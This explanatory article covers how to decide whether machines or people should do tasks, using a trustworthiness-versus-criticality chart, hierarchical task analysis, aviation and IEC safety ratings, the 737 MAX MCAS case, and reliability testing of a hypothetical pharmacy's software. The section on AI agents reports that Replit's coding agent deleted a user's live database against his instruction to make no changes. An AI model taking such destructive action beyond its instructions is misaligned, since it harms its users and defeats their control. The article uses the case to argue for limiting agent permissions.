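# Trusted system or trusted human: deciding whether a machine or a person should do a task

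## The two-axis chart of trustworthiness and criticality

When an organisation acquires a machine that can do part of its staff's work, someone has to decide which tasks the machine will do, which will stay with people and which the two will share. Engineers call this decision function allocation, and they were arguing about it decades before present-day artificial intelligence. One common method uses a chart with one axis for how trustworthy the machine is and another for how critical the task is. A line across the chart separates the cases where the machine should do the work from those where a person should.

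A hypothetical hospital pharmacy has new software for handling medication orders. The software could sort the morning's routine orders so that porters make fewer trips. If it sorts them badly, a porter walks further than necessary. It could also check the dose on every chemotherapy order and release the order for preparation, where a mistake such as missing a tenfold overdose may kill a patient. Most managers would readily hand over the sorting but hesitate over the dose check. The practical question is what they would need to know to decide.

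### Trust, trustworthiness and criticality

Trustworthiness is how well a system or person performs a given task within assigned limits, as far as the evidence shows. Trust is someone's willingness to rely on that system or person. In an essay on trust in AI, Kara distinguishes the two terms, which people often confuse, by describing trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property that justifies it. Either can exist without the other. Pharmacists may leave software with an excellent record unused because they dislike it, or rely on poor software because its interface makes its answers look certain.

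*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) breaks the path from trustworthiness to reliance into steps. A system has an actual trustworthiness, and a person forms a perceived trustworthiness from whatever cues are available. That perception influences the person's trust, which may or may not lead to trusting behaviour, such as acting on the system's output. Mistakes can enter early in this process. For example, two people can reach different views of the same system because one goes by first-hand use and the other by a certification label.

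*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) defines a trustworthy system as one that behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, attacks, misuse and unpredictable events. A dose checker that handles correctly entered orders but fails when a tired doctor types milligrams instead of micrograms does not meet this standard. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey, has a similar chart that plots the consequence of actions against confidence in the machine making the decision. The two-axis chart needs actual trustworthiness instead, because a good sales demonstration can raise confidence in a machine without preventing any errors.

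Criticality is how much harm a wrong result does, given how far people can reverse it and how soon they notice it. It is a property of the task, so it stays the same whether a person or a machine does the work. Someone can fix a badly sorted queue in minutes, but nobody can take back an overdose once the patient has received it.

A trusted system here means a machine that may do a task without a person approving each result. A trusted human does the task or makes the final decision on it. In computer security, however, a trusted system is one whose failure would break a security policy, whether or not it deserves to be trusted.

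### The chart and its four corners

Sifakis (2019) draws the chart as a square in *Autonomous Systems*, the slides of a conference talk given that July. The horizontal axis is system trustworthiness, from 0 (no guarantee at all) to 1 (full guarantees). The vertical axis is task criticality, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (a very severe impact). A diagonal runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. Sifakis labels the area below it "Trusted System" and the area above it "Trusted Human". He may not have been the first to use those labels, and he doesn't claim credit for the line. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, a Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture that September, he introduced it as "what people call the automation frontier".

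The chart plots the task's criticality on the vertical axis and the system's trustworthiness on the horizontal axis. If the resulting point falls below the diagonal, the system may do the task.

The bottom right corner holds trivial tasks and trustworthy machines, where the case for using the system is easy to make. The pharmacy's order sorting belongs there once the software has been shown to sort properly. Cost can still favor a person. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a strategy of economic allocation, under which a person keeps a task that a machine could do whenever the machine would cost more than the person's wages. The chart doesn't account for cost or for whether the staff want the work.

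Tasks in the top left corner are dangerous and the system is poor at them, so a person should do them. Sifakis gives nursing, teaching, investing and system design as examples of work that machines had not taken over, and explains that such work requires understanding the situation well and handling several goals at once. Unproven systems also belong on the left, because trustworthiness rests on evidence. A new dose checker starts there however well it was designed, and moves right only as people collect results.

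Where trustworthiness and criticality are both low, the diagonal doesn't clearly favour the machine or the person, and a trial makes sense because errors have minor consequences and each one teaches something. MITRE (2017), the American research organisation, suggested constraining an autonomous system at first so that its failures do little harm, and relaxing the constraints as confidence grows. It compared this to the rules for twin-engined airliners, which allow flights further from a diversion airport as the aircraft prove reliable. A task's height on the chart therefore depends partly on design. If the invented pharmacy runs its dose checker only on orders that a pharmacist has already checked, an overdose that the software misses reaches no patient, so the task is harmless for as long as the arrangement lasts.

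The top right corner, where the task is dangerous and the system is highly trustworthy, is the disputed one. The diagonal alone would allow a good enough system to do any task. Some engineering practice is consistent with this, and Sifakis puts train driving, aircraft landing and anti-lock brakes among the automated tasks. Part of the dispute is about what counts as good enough. Sifakis told his Heidelberg audience that manufacturers may not change even a line of software or a hardware component in a certified aircraft, and that they buy processors for fifty years of production. *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* (Douglas, 2019) also reports from the lecture that carmakers, by contrast, offered large numbers of accident-free miles as evidence and sent out new software every month. Sifakis had concluded in 2018 that partial autonomy was the realistic choice for critical,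 complex systems given the state of the art. He based that judgement on the evidence available then, and better evidence could overturn it.

Other objections to the chart would remain even with better evidence. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes a weapon system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides munitions into them, but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby. The system performs excellently, yet nobody should call it trustworthy, so the paper rejects any single scale of trustworthiness because it would combine several different things. A defender of the chart can answer that the task description was wrong. If the task is to hit vehicles only where civilians are safe, the same system performs badly and moves left on the chart. That answer seems right, but only for the harms that somebody thought to include in the task.

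Sifakis (2023), in *AI*, would also withhold decision-making power from a system unless it uses reliable information in a neutral way and the performance gain is proportionate to the loss of human control. The loss of control therefore counts as a drawback in itself, separate from errors, and a point on the chart cannot show it.

People's behaviour also departs from the diagonal in this corner. Schlicker and colleagues note that people who trust a system highly may still do the task themselves when they see the risks as high. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes the same instinct in public debate, where people want a human to make the final decision more as the risk rises. The columnist doubts that this helps much when the machine works far faster than anyone can follow, because the person nominally in charge then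 has little control over the decision.

### Why the boundary slopes

The diagonal line means that the more critical a task is, the more trustworthy a machine must be to do it. The reason is roughly arithmetical, since errors that do ten times as much harm must be ten times rarer for the total harm to stay the same. A vertical line would instead set one pass mark for machines on every task, so the pharmacy's sorting software would have to be as reliable as its dose checker. A horizontal line would keep every task above a certain criticality for people, however good the machines became.

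Safety engineers already set stricter reliability requirements for critical systems, such as civil aircraft, than for less critical ones, such as cotton harvesters. Sifakis said in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture that the probability of a failure in a civil aircraft must be of the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight, which is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that the literature pays little attention to how critical an application is. It describes a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-1, that sorts systems into two classes. High-risk systems, meaning those that bear on safety, security, privacy or ethics, must come with evidence of trustworthiness or a justification for its absence. Low-risk systems face looser demands. On the chart, this would be a single step instead of a slope. A step is easier to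 administer, but it treats all systems in a class alike. The paper criticizes the specification for not identifying which qualities matter for a given application. A self-driving car, for instance, needs safety above all, possibly at the expense of other qualities.

The 45-degree angle of the diagonal means very little. Sifakis scaled both axes from 0 to 1 for simplicity, and nobody has said what a criticality of 0.6 means or how it compares with a trustworthiness of 0.6. A different scale on either axis could bend the line. On the chart, a system with a trustworthiness of 0.7 may do a task with a criticality of 0.6, but that result only reflects the choice of scale. The upward slope is sound as a qualitative claim that more critical tasks require more trustworthiness, but the line's exact position has to be calculated from real error rates and losses.

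Sifakis describes two departures from the diagonal. At the low end, people accept a less trustworthy system in return for better performance, as when they use a free web service that sometimes fails. At the high end, they demand more of a machine than the diagonal requires, because they accept human error more readily than machine failure. Both are observations about trust, and they do not settle whether a decision-maker should apply the stricter standard at the high end, which may exclude a system that would have harmed fewer people. The public's reaction still has some justification, since Sifakis points out that machines are not accountable for their behaviour, and that after an accident caused by a person, someone can usually explain why it happened.

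### Arrangements between the extremes

Few real tasks are assigned entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Sifakis places car driving, trading, radiological diagnosis and brain surgery in a middle group, where the question is how much of the work the machine should do. He expects most progress to come from people and machines working together. Three basic ways of dividing the work recur.

**The person approves each result.** For example, software proposes a chemotherapy order, which isn't released until a pharmacist agrees. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. Nahavandi's *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* describes such machines as working for a time and then stopping for the person.

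**The person monitors and can intervene.** The software releases orders by itself while a pharmacist watches and can stop it, which engineers call having a human on the loop. Approval and monitoring are adjacent steps on a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Inagaki reproduces. At step 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at step 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the pharmacist is called away, the order waits under approval but goes out under monitoring.

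**The machine checks the person.** Here the pharmacist decides and the software raises an alarm if the dose looks wrong. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) uses the term machine-in-the-loop for designs that keep the person in the main role while the machine assists. Aviation has long used such designs, sometimes with bad results. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as a warning system alerted them to high ground, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. The warning system had no authority to retract the brake itself. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to do so could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake together.

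An allocation can also change during a task. Pilots usually steer and manage altitude themselves during take-off, often hand both functions to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the landing. A single point on the chart cannot represent these changes, because the demands of the task and the pilot's state both shift during the flight.

### Fitts, Jordan, and Lee and See

Comparisons of people with machines are older than the chart. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what each did better. Inagaki gives the list in full, and a shortened version follows.

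| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
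| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list was explicitly about the machines of its time, and its entry on storing information is now badly out of date. Inagaki reports more fundamental objections that the list is too general and has no numbers, and that using it requires data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist.

In 1963 Jordan objected to comparing humans with machines at all. Sheridan, drawing on Jordan, later wrote that designers should throw out the comparison but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two complement each other. On that view, the pharmacy's managers are wrong to ask whether the software or the pharmacist is better. A good design uses both the software, which can do arithmetic without fatigue, and the pharmacist, who knows that this patient's kidneys are failing. This is a strong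 objection to any chart with only two regions, but somebody still has to compare options to decide whether the pair does better than either alone.

By 2004 the main concern had shifted from what machines could do to whether people relied on them sensibly. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship went off course and eventually ran aground. People who distrust automation may not use it at all, which Lee and See call disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and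 lost the benefit.

Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be too coarse. It has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and low specificity when people trust or distrust a whole system regardless of which function they are using. A pharmacist who relies on the dose checker because the same software sorts orders well makes the second mistake. Lee and See's calibration diagram plots trust against trustworthiness, and the two match at points on its diagonal. Readers can easily confuse this diagonal with the automation frontier, which is only a border between two regions on the chart of trustworthiness and criticality.

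### The missing axis

The chart has an axis for the system's trustworthiness but none for the human's. Tasks above the diagonal go to a person because the system isn't trustworthy enough for them, but the person's trustworthiness isn't tested. In a hypothetical case, a task has a criticality of 0.9 and the system scores 0.7 for trustworthiness, so the task goes to a person. If the person scored 0.6 on the same scale, the task would have gone to the worse performer. Since neither reaches 0.9, it might be more sensible to combine them, redesign the task or stop doing it.

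Fitts's list, despite its faults, covered both people and machines. The framework in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* for deciding which tasks to delegate also covers both, counting human ability under the difficulty of the task and machine ability under trust. Leaving the person out is a natural mistake because it fits a common intuition that people are generally more capable than computers. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) found this reasoning among its respondents and calls it human favouritism. One respondent wanted justice left entirely to humans. The paper warns that such reasoning can overestimate what people can do.

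People get tired and work under time pressure, as Inagaki observes, so a person who outperforms the machine at nine in the morning may not do so at the end of a long shift. Human error rates can be measured just as machine error rates can, and where the boundary falls depends on the difference between them. Shared arrangements need to be measured separately, because a pharmacist with an alarm may catch more wrong doses than either the pharmacist or the software alone, or fewer than the pharmacist alone if the alarm makes the pharmacist careless.

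## Splitting the work into tasks and rating how critical each is

The two-axis chart handles one task at a time, but employers hire people and buy software for whole jobs, so it's better to split a job into tasks before rating it. Checking medication orders, for example, includes reading labels, doing sums, telephoning doctors and deciding whether a patient can safely have a drug, and mistakes in these tasks do very different amounts of harm. An average rating for the whole job would hide the dangerous tasks, while a rating based on the most dangerous one would leave people doing trivial work that software could do well enough.

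From here on, the example is the invented pharmacy, with fixed numbers. It handles 10,000 medication orders a month, including routine refills and chemotherapy doses. A harmful error costs an average of $50 for a refill and $200,000 for a chemotherapy dose, counting both the harm to the patient and the expense of putting things right.

### Hierarchical task analysis

*Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes a method for splitting up work. Annett and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s, originally to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. It starts from goals instead of activities, because people doing complex work may reach the same goal in different ways on different days. A list of a pharmacist's actions, such as looking at a screen and pressing a key, wouldn't show what the pharmacist is trying to prevent.

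The method has seven steps, given here as the pharmacy's managers might follow them:

1. Decide the purpose, which is to allocate order checking between software and staff.
2. Agree with pharmacists, doctors and managers on the goals and on how to measure success, such as the number of wrong doses that reach patients.
3. Choose sources of information, such as incident records, interviews and direct observation.
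4. Draft the breakdown into smaller and smaller operations.
5. Take the draft back to the same people and correct it.
6. Pick out the operations where failure matters most.
7. Propose reasons for those failures, with remedies, and test them.

The draft from step 4 might look like this:

- 0\. Supply the right medicine for each order
  - 1\. Identify the patient and the type of order
  - 2\. Check the order
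    - 2.1 Check the drug against allergies and other medicines
    - 2.2 Check the dose
    - 2.3 Settle any doubt with the doctor
  - 3\. Prepare the medicine
  - 4\. Release it and record the release

Each operation needs a goal, an input that starts it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been met. For operation 2.2, the input is a new order, the action is to recalculate the dose, and the feedback is whether the two figures agree. Annett notes that such a description fits a human or a machine equally well, which makes it useful for allocation. The breakdown also needs a plan, a rule for when to do each operation. Here, the plan is to do 2.3 only if 2.1 or 2.2 has raised a doubt.

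Plans often contain the cases that a simple account of a job leaves out. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which entering a price, three levels down, splits into five operations. The cashier scans a bar code if there is one, but may also have to weigh loose goods, use a sheet of codes, key in a code or type the price by hand, so a shop that buys scanners has automated only one of the five. Interviews can also miss such details. In one case that Annett saw himself, skilled operators could not say which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment showed that they were going by the sound of the machinery, not the sight of the product, so a machine with only a camera would have lacked the information they used.

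Tasks can be split indefinitely, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Annett's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences is acceptably low. The analyst can therefore leave sorting refills as one item and spend the time on chemotherapy. The chart separates roughly the same two quantities, since the probability of failure depends on who does the task and the severity is part of criticality. Often nobody has data for either quantity at this stage, and Annett accepts estimates.

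AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the American health research agency, warns that the method takes a lot of time and labour for large tasks, and that the result is mainly descriptive and seldom leads directly to a design. Annett would dispute "descriptive", because he defines analysis as a search for sources of error and their remedies, but he agrees that the method supplies no ready-made list of solutions. The pharmacy's managers can use it to find where a wrong dose could go unnoticed, but they still have to decide who should check for it.

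### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

Even a small task such as checking a dose has some parts that suit a person and others that suit a machine. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting.

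Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation mainly concerns decision-making. The 2000 model gives every stage its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, and designers can set each one separately. Even a photocopier that sorts, collates and staples pages automates the action stage. The three researchers advised designers to choose a provisional level for each stage, then examine its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. Designers should next consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its errors. The researchers accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the machine was reliable, but were much more cautious about automating high-risk decisions.

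The invented pharmacy could split its check of a chemotherapy dose as follows:

| Stage | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting the patient's height, weight, blood results and earlier doses | Software |
| Analysing it | Calculating the expected dose and comparing it with the order | Software, with its working visible to the pharmacist |
| Deciding | Releasing the order, holding it or querying it with the doctor | Pharmacist, with a recommendation from the software |
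| Acting | Recording the decision, printing the label and sending the order for preparation | Software, once the pharmacist has decided |

This can fail even though a person makes the decision. Suppose a nurse weighs a patient at 176 pounds (80 kilograms) and types 176 into a box meant for kilograms. Doctors base many chemotherapy doses on body surface area, and a common formula for it multiplies height in centimetres by weight in kilograms, divides by 3,600 and takes the square root. For a patient 170 centimetres tall, the mistake raises the calculated area from 1.94 to 2.88 square metres. A dose of 75 milligrams per square metre then rises from 146 to 216 milligrams, an increase of nearly half. The doctor's order came from the same record, so it matches the software's calculation, and the pharmacist who compares them releases the dose.

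Obtaining the weight is therefore about as critical as deciding on the dose, although it looks like clerical work. Each stage needs its own rating, based on what would happen if an error there passed through all the later stages.

The model is better at describing an arrangement than at predicting how well it will work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also want researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The pharmacy can use the table above as a list of who does what, but its managers have to watch the pharmacists to find out whether they really look at the software's working.

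### Five questions for rating criticality

A team can rate the criticality of each task in the breakdown by answering five questions about an error that gets through:

1. How badly could it hurt one person, or how much could it cost them?
2. How many people would it affect? Checking one order affects one patient, but updating the table of maximum doses affects every patient whose order someone checks against it.
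3. Can anyone undo it, and at what cost?
4. How long will it be before someone notices?
5. How long is there to correct it before the harm is done?

The last two answers matter mainly relative to each other. An error that is easy to undo only in the first hour is as bad as an irreversible one if nobody notices it until the next day.

It's tempting to score each answer from 1 to 5 and take the average, but this can go badly wrong. A fatal, irreversible error that affects one patient would get a low score on the second question, which would pull down the total, even though the patient is just as dead. Estimating the loss directly avoids the problem. If *u* is the share of harmful errors that nobody corrects in time, *H* is the average harm from those, and *C* is the average cost of an error that someone does correct in time, then the average loss per harmful error is

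*L* = *u* × *H* + (1 − *u*) × *C*.

Suppose staff or patients correct nine in ten of the pharmacy's refill errors at a cost of $20 each, and the tenth costs $320. The average cost per error is $18 plus $32, or $50. For chemotherapy, suppose staff notice 80 in 100 errors soon enough to prevent lasting harm, and extra treatment costs $30,000 for each. The other 20 cause deaths and permanent injuries, with an average loss of $880,000. The average cost per error is then $24,000 plus $176,000, or $200,000.

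| | Routine refill | Chemotherapy dose |
|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic harm | A few days without a mild medicine | Death from an overdose |
| People affected by one error | One | One |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by exchanging the package | Rarely, once the drug is in the body |
| Time before someone notices | Hours or days, often when the patient reads the label | Often days, when symptoms appear or blood counts fall |
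| Time to correct it | Days | Until the infusion starts, with limited treatment afterwards |
| Average loss per harmful error | $50 | $200,000 |
| Rating | Low | Very high |

One chemotherapy error therefore causes as much loss as 4,000 refill errors. If the pharmacy tolerated a harmful error in one of every 100 refills, it could tolerate no more than one in every 400,000 chemotherapy orders to keep the average loss per order the same, and it would be hard to prove that the error rate was that low.

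The $50 figure for routine refills is wrong if they include repeat orders for insulin or blood thinners, because a mistake with either can kill. The pharmacy has to put those orders in another category. People can also object on moral grounds to putting a dollar value on a death. The managers could use ranked categories instead, but then they couldn't calculate with the results, and they'd still have to judge how much worse one category is than the next.

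An average also requires some idea of how often each result occurs. Nobody has that for a new system or a new use of an old one, so it is safer to rate the task by its worst realistic result until experience justifies a lower rating.

### How aviation and industrial safety engineers rate failures

Engineers have used scales of this kind for decades, with numbers attached. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, sorts failures into five classes by their effects and gives an acceptable probability for each:

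| Class of failure | Typical effect on people other than the crew | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

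The bottom row gives the one-in-a-billion target that Sifakis cited for civil aircraft. Starting from minor, each increase in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so the table follows the chart's sloping boundary in steps. Each limit applies to a single failure condition, such as losing a particular control.

Besides its numerical requirements, the FAA requires that no single fault cause a catastrophic failure, apart from a few cases where the physics or the conditions make the fault almost inconceivable. Engineers must also remove hidden faults where they practically can, and limit how long the rest stay hidden, for example with automatic checks at power-up. That limit corresponds to the question about how soon someone notices an error. For the crew, however, the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response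 isn't too much work, engineers may assume that pilots will respond correctly, though specialists have to review that assumption and may need to confirm it in a simulator.

Outside aviation, a widely used standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signalling. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. IEC (2022) stresses that a level belongs to a safety function, not to a piece of equipment. An example of a function is opening a certain valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The levels correspond to how far the function reduces a risk:

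| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

If an accident would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection, a function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes it about once in 800 years, though the accident is just as deadly when it happens. To choose a safety integrity level, engineers compare the unprotected risk with the risk they will tolerate, after allowing for other safeguards. One tool for this is the risk graph in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, which is based partly on whether people could avoid the danger and how likely it is to arise. One possible result is that a single electronic system is not enough, whatever its quality.

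The reduction factors suit functions that operate rarely. HSE, the British safety regulator, sets the threshold at once a year. For functions that operate less often than that, engineers state the chance that the function fails when needed, and for those that operate more often or continuously, they state failures per hour. For continuous operation, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, close to the aviation target.

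A pharmacy would have to adapt these figures, because they are per hour and its work is more naturally counted in orders. It can still rate each function by what happens when it fails, and record which other safeguards the rating assumes. If the managers later drop a second check because the software seems good, any rating that assumed that check no longer holds.

Mistakes at this early stage are common. IEC reports a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, that traced 44% of them to the specification, which states what the system has to do. Another 20% came from changes made after the system entered service, and only 15% from design and implementation.

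### MCAS, the flight-control software that Boeing rated too low

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. In both accidents, which killed 346 people in total, MCAS received a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

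The version of MCAS that Boeing first assessed worked only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-forces were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft needed help at low speed too, so Boeing extended MCAS to work there, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. The limit applied to each activation separately, so when a pilot used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS could start again a few seconds later and move the stabiliser by another 2.5 degrees. The Lion Air crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control.

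Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The ban on single faults covers catastrophic failures, so the rating allowed a design in which MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing based the rating on the belief that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without simulating the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore didn't face the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same fault set off in the accidents.

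There had been evidence that pilots might not respond as quickly as assumed. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed engineers to assume a response time of about four seconds. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that they had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

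The FAA did not carry out a new safety assessment when MCAS's authority grew. The agency later explained that the change did not affect what engineers considered the most critical phase, high-speed cruise, and that aircraft often need larger control movements at low speed. This explanation is partly right, because the same movement of the stabiliser has less effect at lower speed. But it covers only the strength of a single push, and leaves out repeated pushes and a crew near the ground with several alarms going and little time to work out the cause. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change, though some of the agency's flight-test staff had. An international panel of aviation authorities had already found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function that someone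 could assess.

Of the five questions, Boeing mainly misjudged the time to notice the error and the time to correct it. It treated the error as reversible, which was true only if the crew understood it soon enough. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high-angle event. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA's 2024 guidance does this. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the same month, standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls.

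### Rating an AI agent by what its permissions allow

MCAS had only one function, and people still lost track of how much it could do. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions through other software, can often do hundreds of things, but managers tend to rate how critical its job is by what it does on an ordinary day.

For rating purposes, an agent's task consists of everything its account permits, including actions nobody intended it to take. Suppose the invented pharmacy sets up an agent to answer patients' questions about refills. The agent looks up a date and sends a reply, and a mistake costs a few dollars. To save time, someone gives it a copy of a senior technician's account, which can also cancel orders and edit the doses in chemotherapy records. If the agent misunderstands a message and changes one of those doses, the loss is $200,000, the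 same as for any other chemotherapy error.

A similar but less serious real case occurred in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. He recovered the data. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Taking away the agent's access to live data made sense because an instruction had failed to stop the deletion.

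This way of rating may make almost every agent critical, since even an email account can do great damage in the wrong hands. Staff have broad permissions too, but nobody rates a receptionist's job by the worst email a receptionist could send. Agents need the stricter standard because an employer usually knows quite a lot about what a receptionist would never do, and has much less experience of a new agent. The high rating can also be easy to lower by limiting the agent's permissions. If the pharmacy gives the agent an account that can only read refill dates and send replies from approved templates, the worst it can do is give a patient the wrong date, and the low rating becomes accurate.

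To rate an agent, the managers should list every action its account allows, including actions it could take through other programs, and answer the five questions for each one. They also need to consider combinations of actions. Reading patient records and sending email may each be safe, but an agent that can do both can send a patient's records to a stranger. The managers should therefore rate the agent again whenever it gets a new permission, even if its usual work stays the same. A legal label such as "high-risk AI" can't replace this rating, because the law generally assigns the label based on the system's intended use, not on what a particular account can do.

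## Measuring how far the system can be trusted

A task's criticality rating gives its height on the chart. Its horizontal position depends on how often the system lets a harmful error through on that task, which someone has to measure. A vendor's accuracy figure, averaged over many tasks, is a poor substitute for that measurement.

### Choosing and marking the test cases

In the basic test, the invented pharmacy runs the software on a set of orders, pharmacists work out the right answer for each one, and the managers count the harmful errors the software missed. The hardest parts are choosing the orders and making sure the pharmacists' answers are correct.

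The test orders must resemble the orders the software will handle. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe reliability predictions as a sophisticated form of extrapolation, which works only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. The same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from results at another. A random sample of the pharmacy's own recent orders is therefore better evidence than a larger set from a different hospital.

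The developers must not have used the test orders to train or adjust the software, or it may do well only because it was fitted to those orders. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, notes that a test set should represent the items of concern and may need a different mix of cases from the training set. This gives the pharmacy a reason to add chemotherapy orders to the test set, since a random sample will contain few of them, and to report their results separately.

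Past orders can't include situations that haven't happened yet, such as a newly launched drug or a change of units when the hospital replaces its records system. The managers can write test orders for these situations themselves, leaving out the patient's weight in some and swapping milligrams for micrograms in others. They can then see whether the software stops and flags an unfamiliar order for human help or clears it as if nothing were wrong. The results don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because the managers chose hard cases.

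Whoever marks the test also has to know the right answers. If the pharmacists marking it find only four in five of the software's misses, then four recorded misses mean about five real ones, and a longer test marked the same way will undercount by the same proportion. One remedy is to plant errors in some of the orders, so that the managers know in advance which errors there are to find.

The managers should record the number of misses and how serious each one was. Based on the average losses in the criticality ratings, four missed refill errors cost $200. If one of the four misses were instead an error in a chemotherapy dose, the total would be $200,150, although the error rate would be the same. The managers should also count false alarms, because software that flagged every order would miss no errors but would be useless.

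### Checking stated confidence against accuracy

Many systems attach a confidence to each answer. If the software is 99% confident about each of 2,000 orders, it should be right about roughly 1,980 of them. Statisticians call a system calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy in this way. (Lee and See applied the same word to people's trust.)

An average over all the orders can hide a large mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the software is right on 1,900 of those 2,000 orders, or 95%, counting false alarms as errors. On another 500 orders, it states 80% confidence and is right on 450, or 90%. It is overconfident by 4 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second, yet its overall average confidence of 95.2% is close to its overall accuracy of 94%. The average of the two groups' gaps, weighted by the number of orders, is 5.2 points.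 This measure is called the expected calibration error.

The first group is the dangerous one, even though its gap is smaller. If the pharmacy uses stated confidence to decide which orders a pharmacist checks, nobody will check the 100 wrong answers given with 99% confidence. Calibration measured on ordinary orders also may not hold for unusual ones, so the managers should measure it separately on the hard cases they wrote.

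### How many cases are enough

If the software misses no harmful errors in *n* orders, its true rate of misses per order, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of getting through *n* orders without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 300 orders, the rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, and it takes 3,000 orders without a miss to lower the bound to 0.1%.

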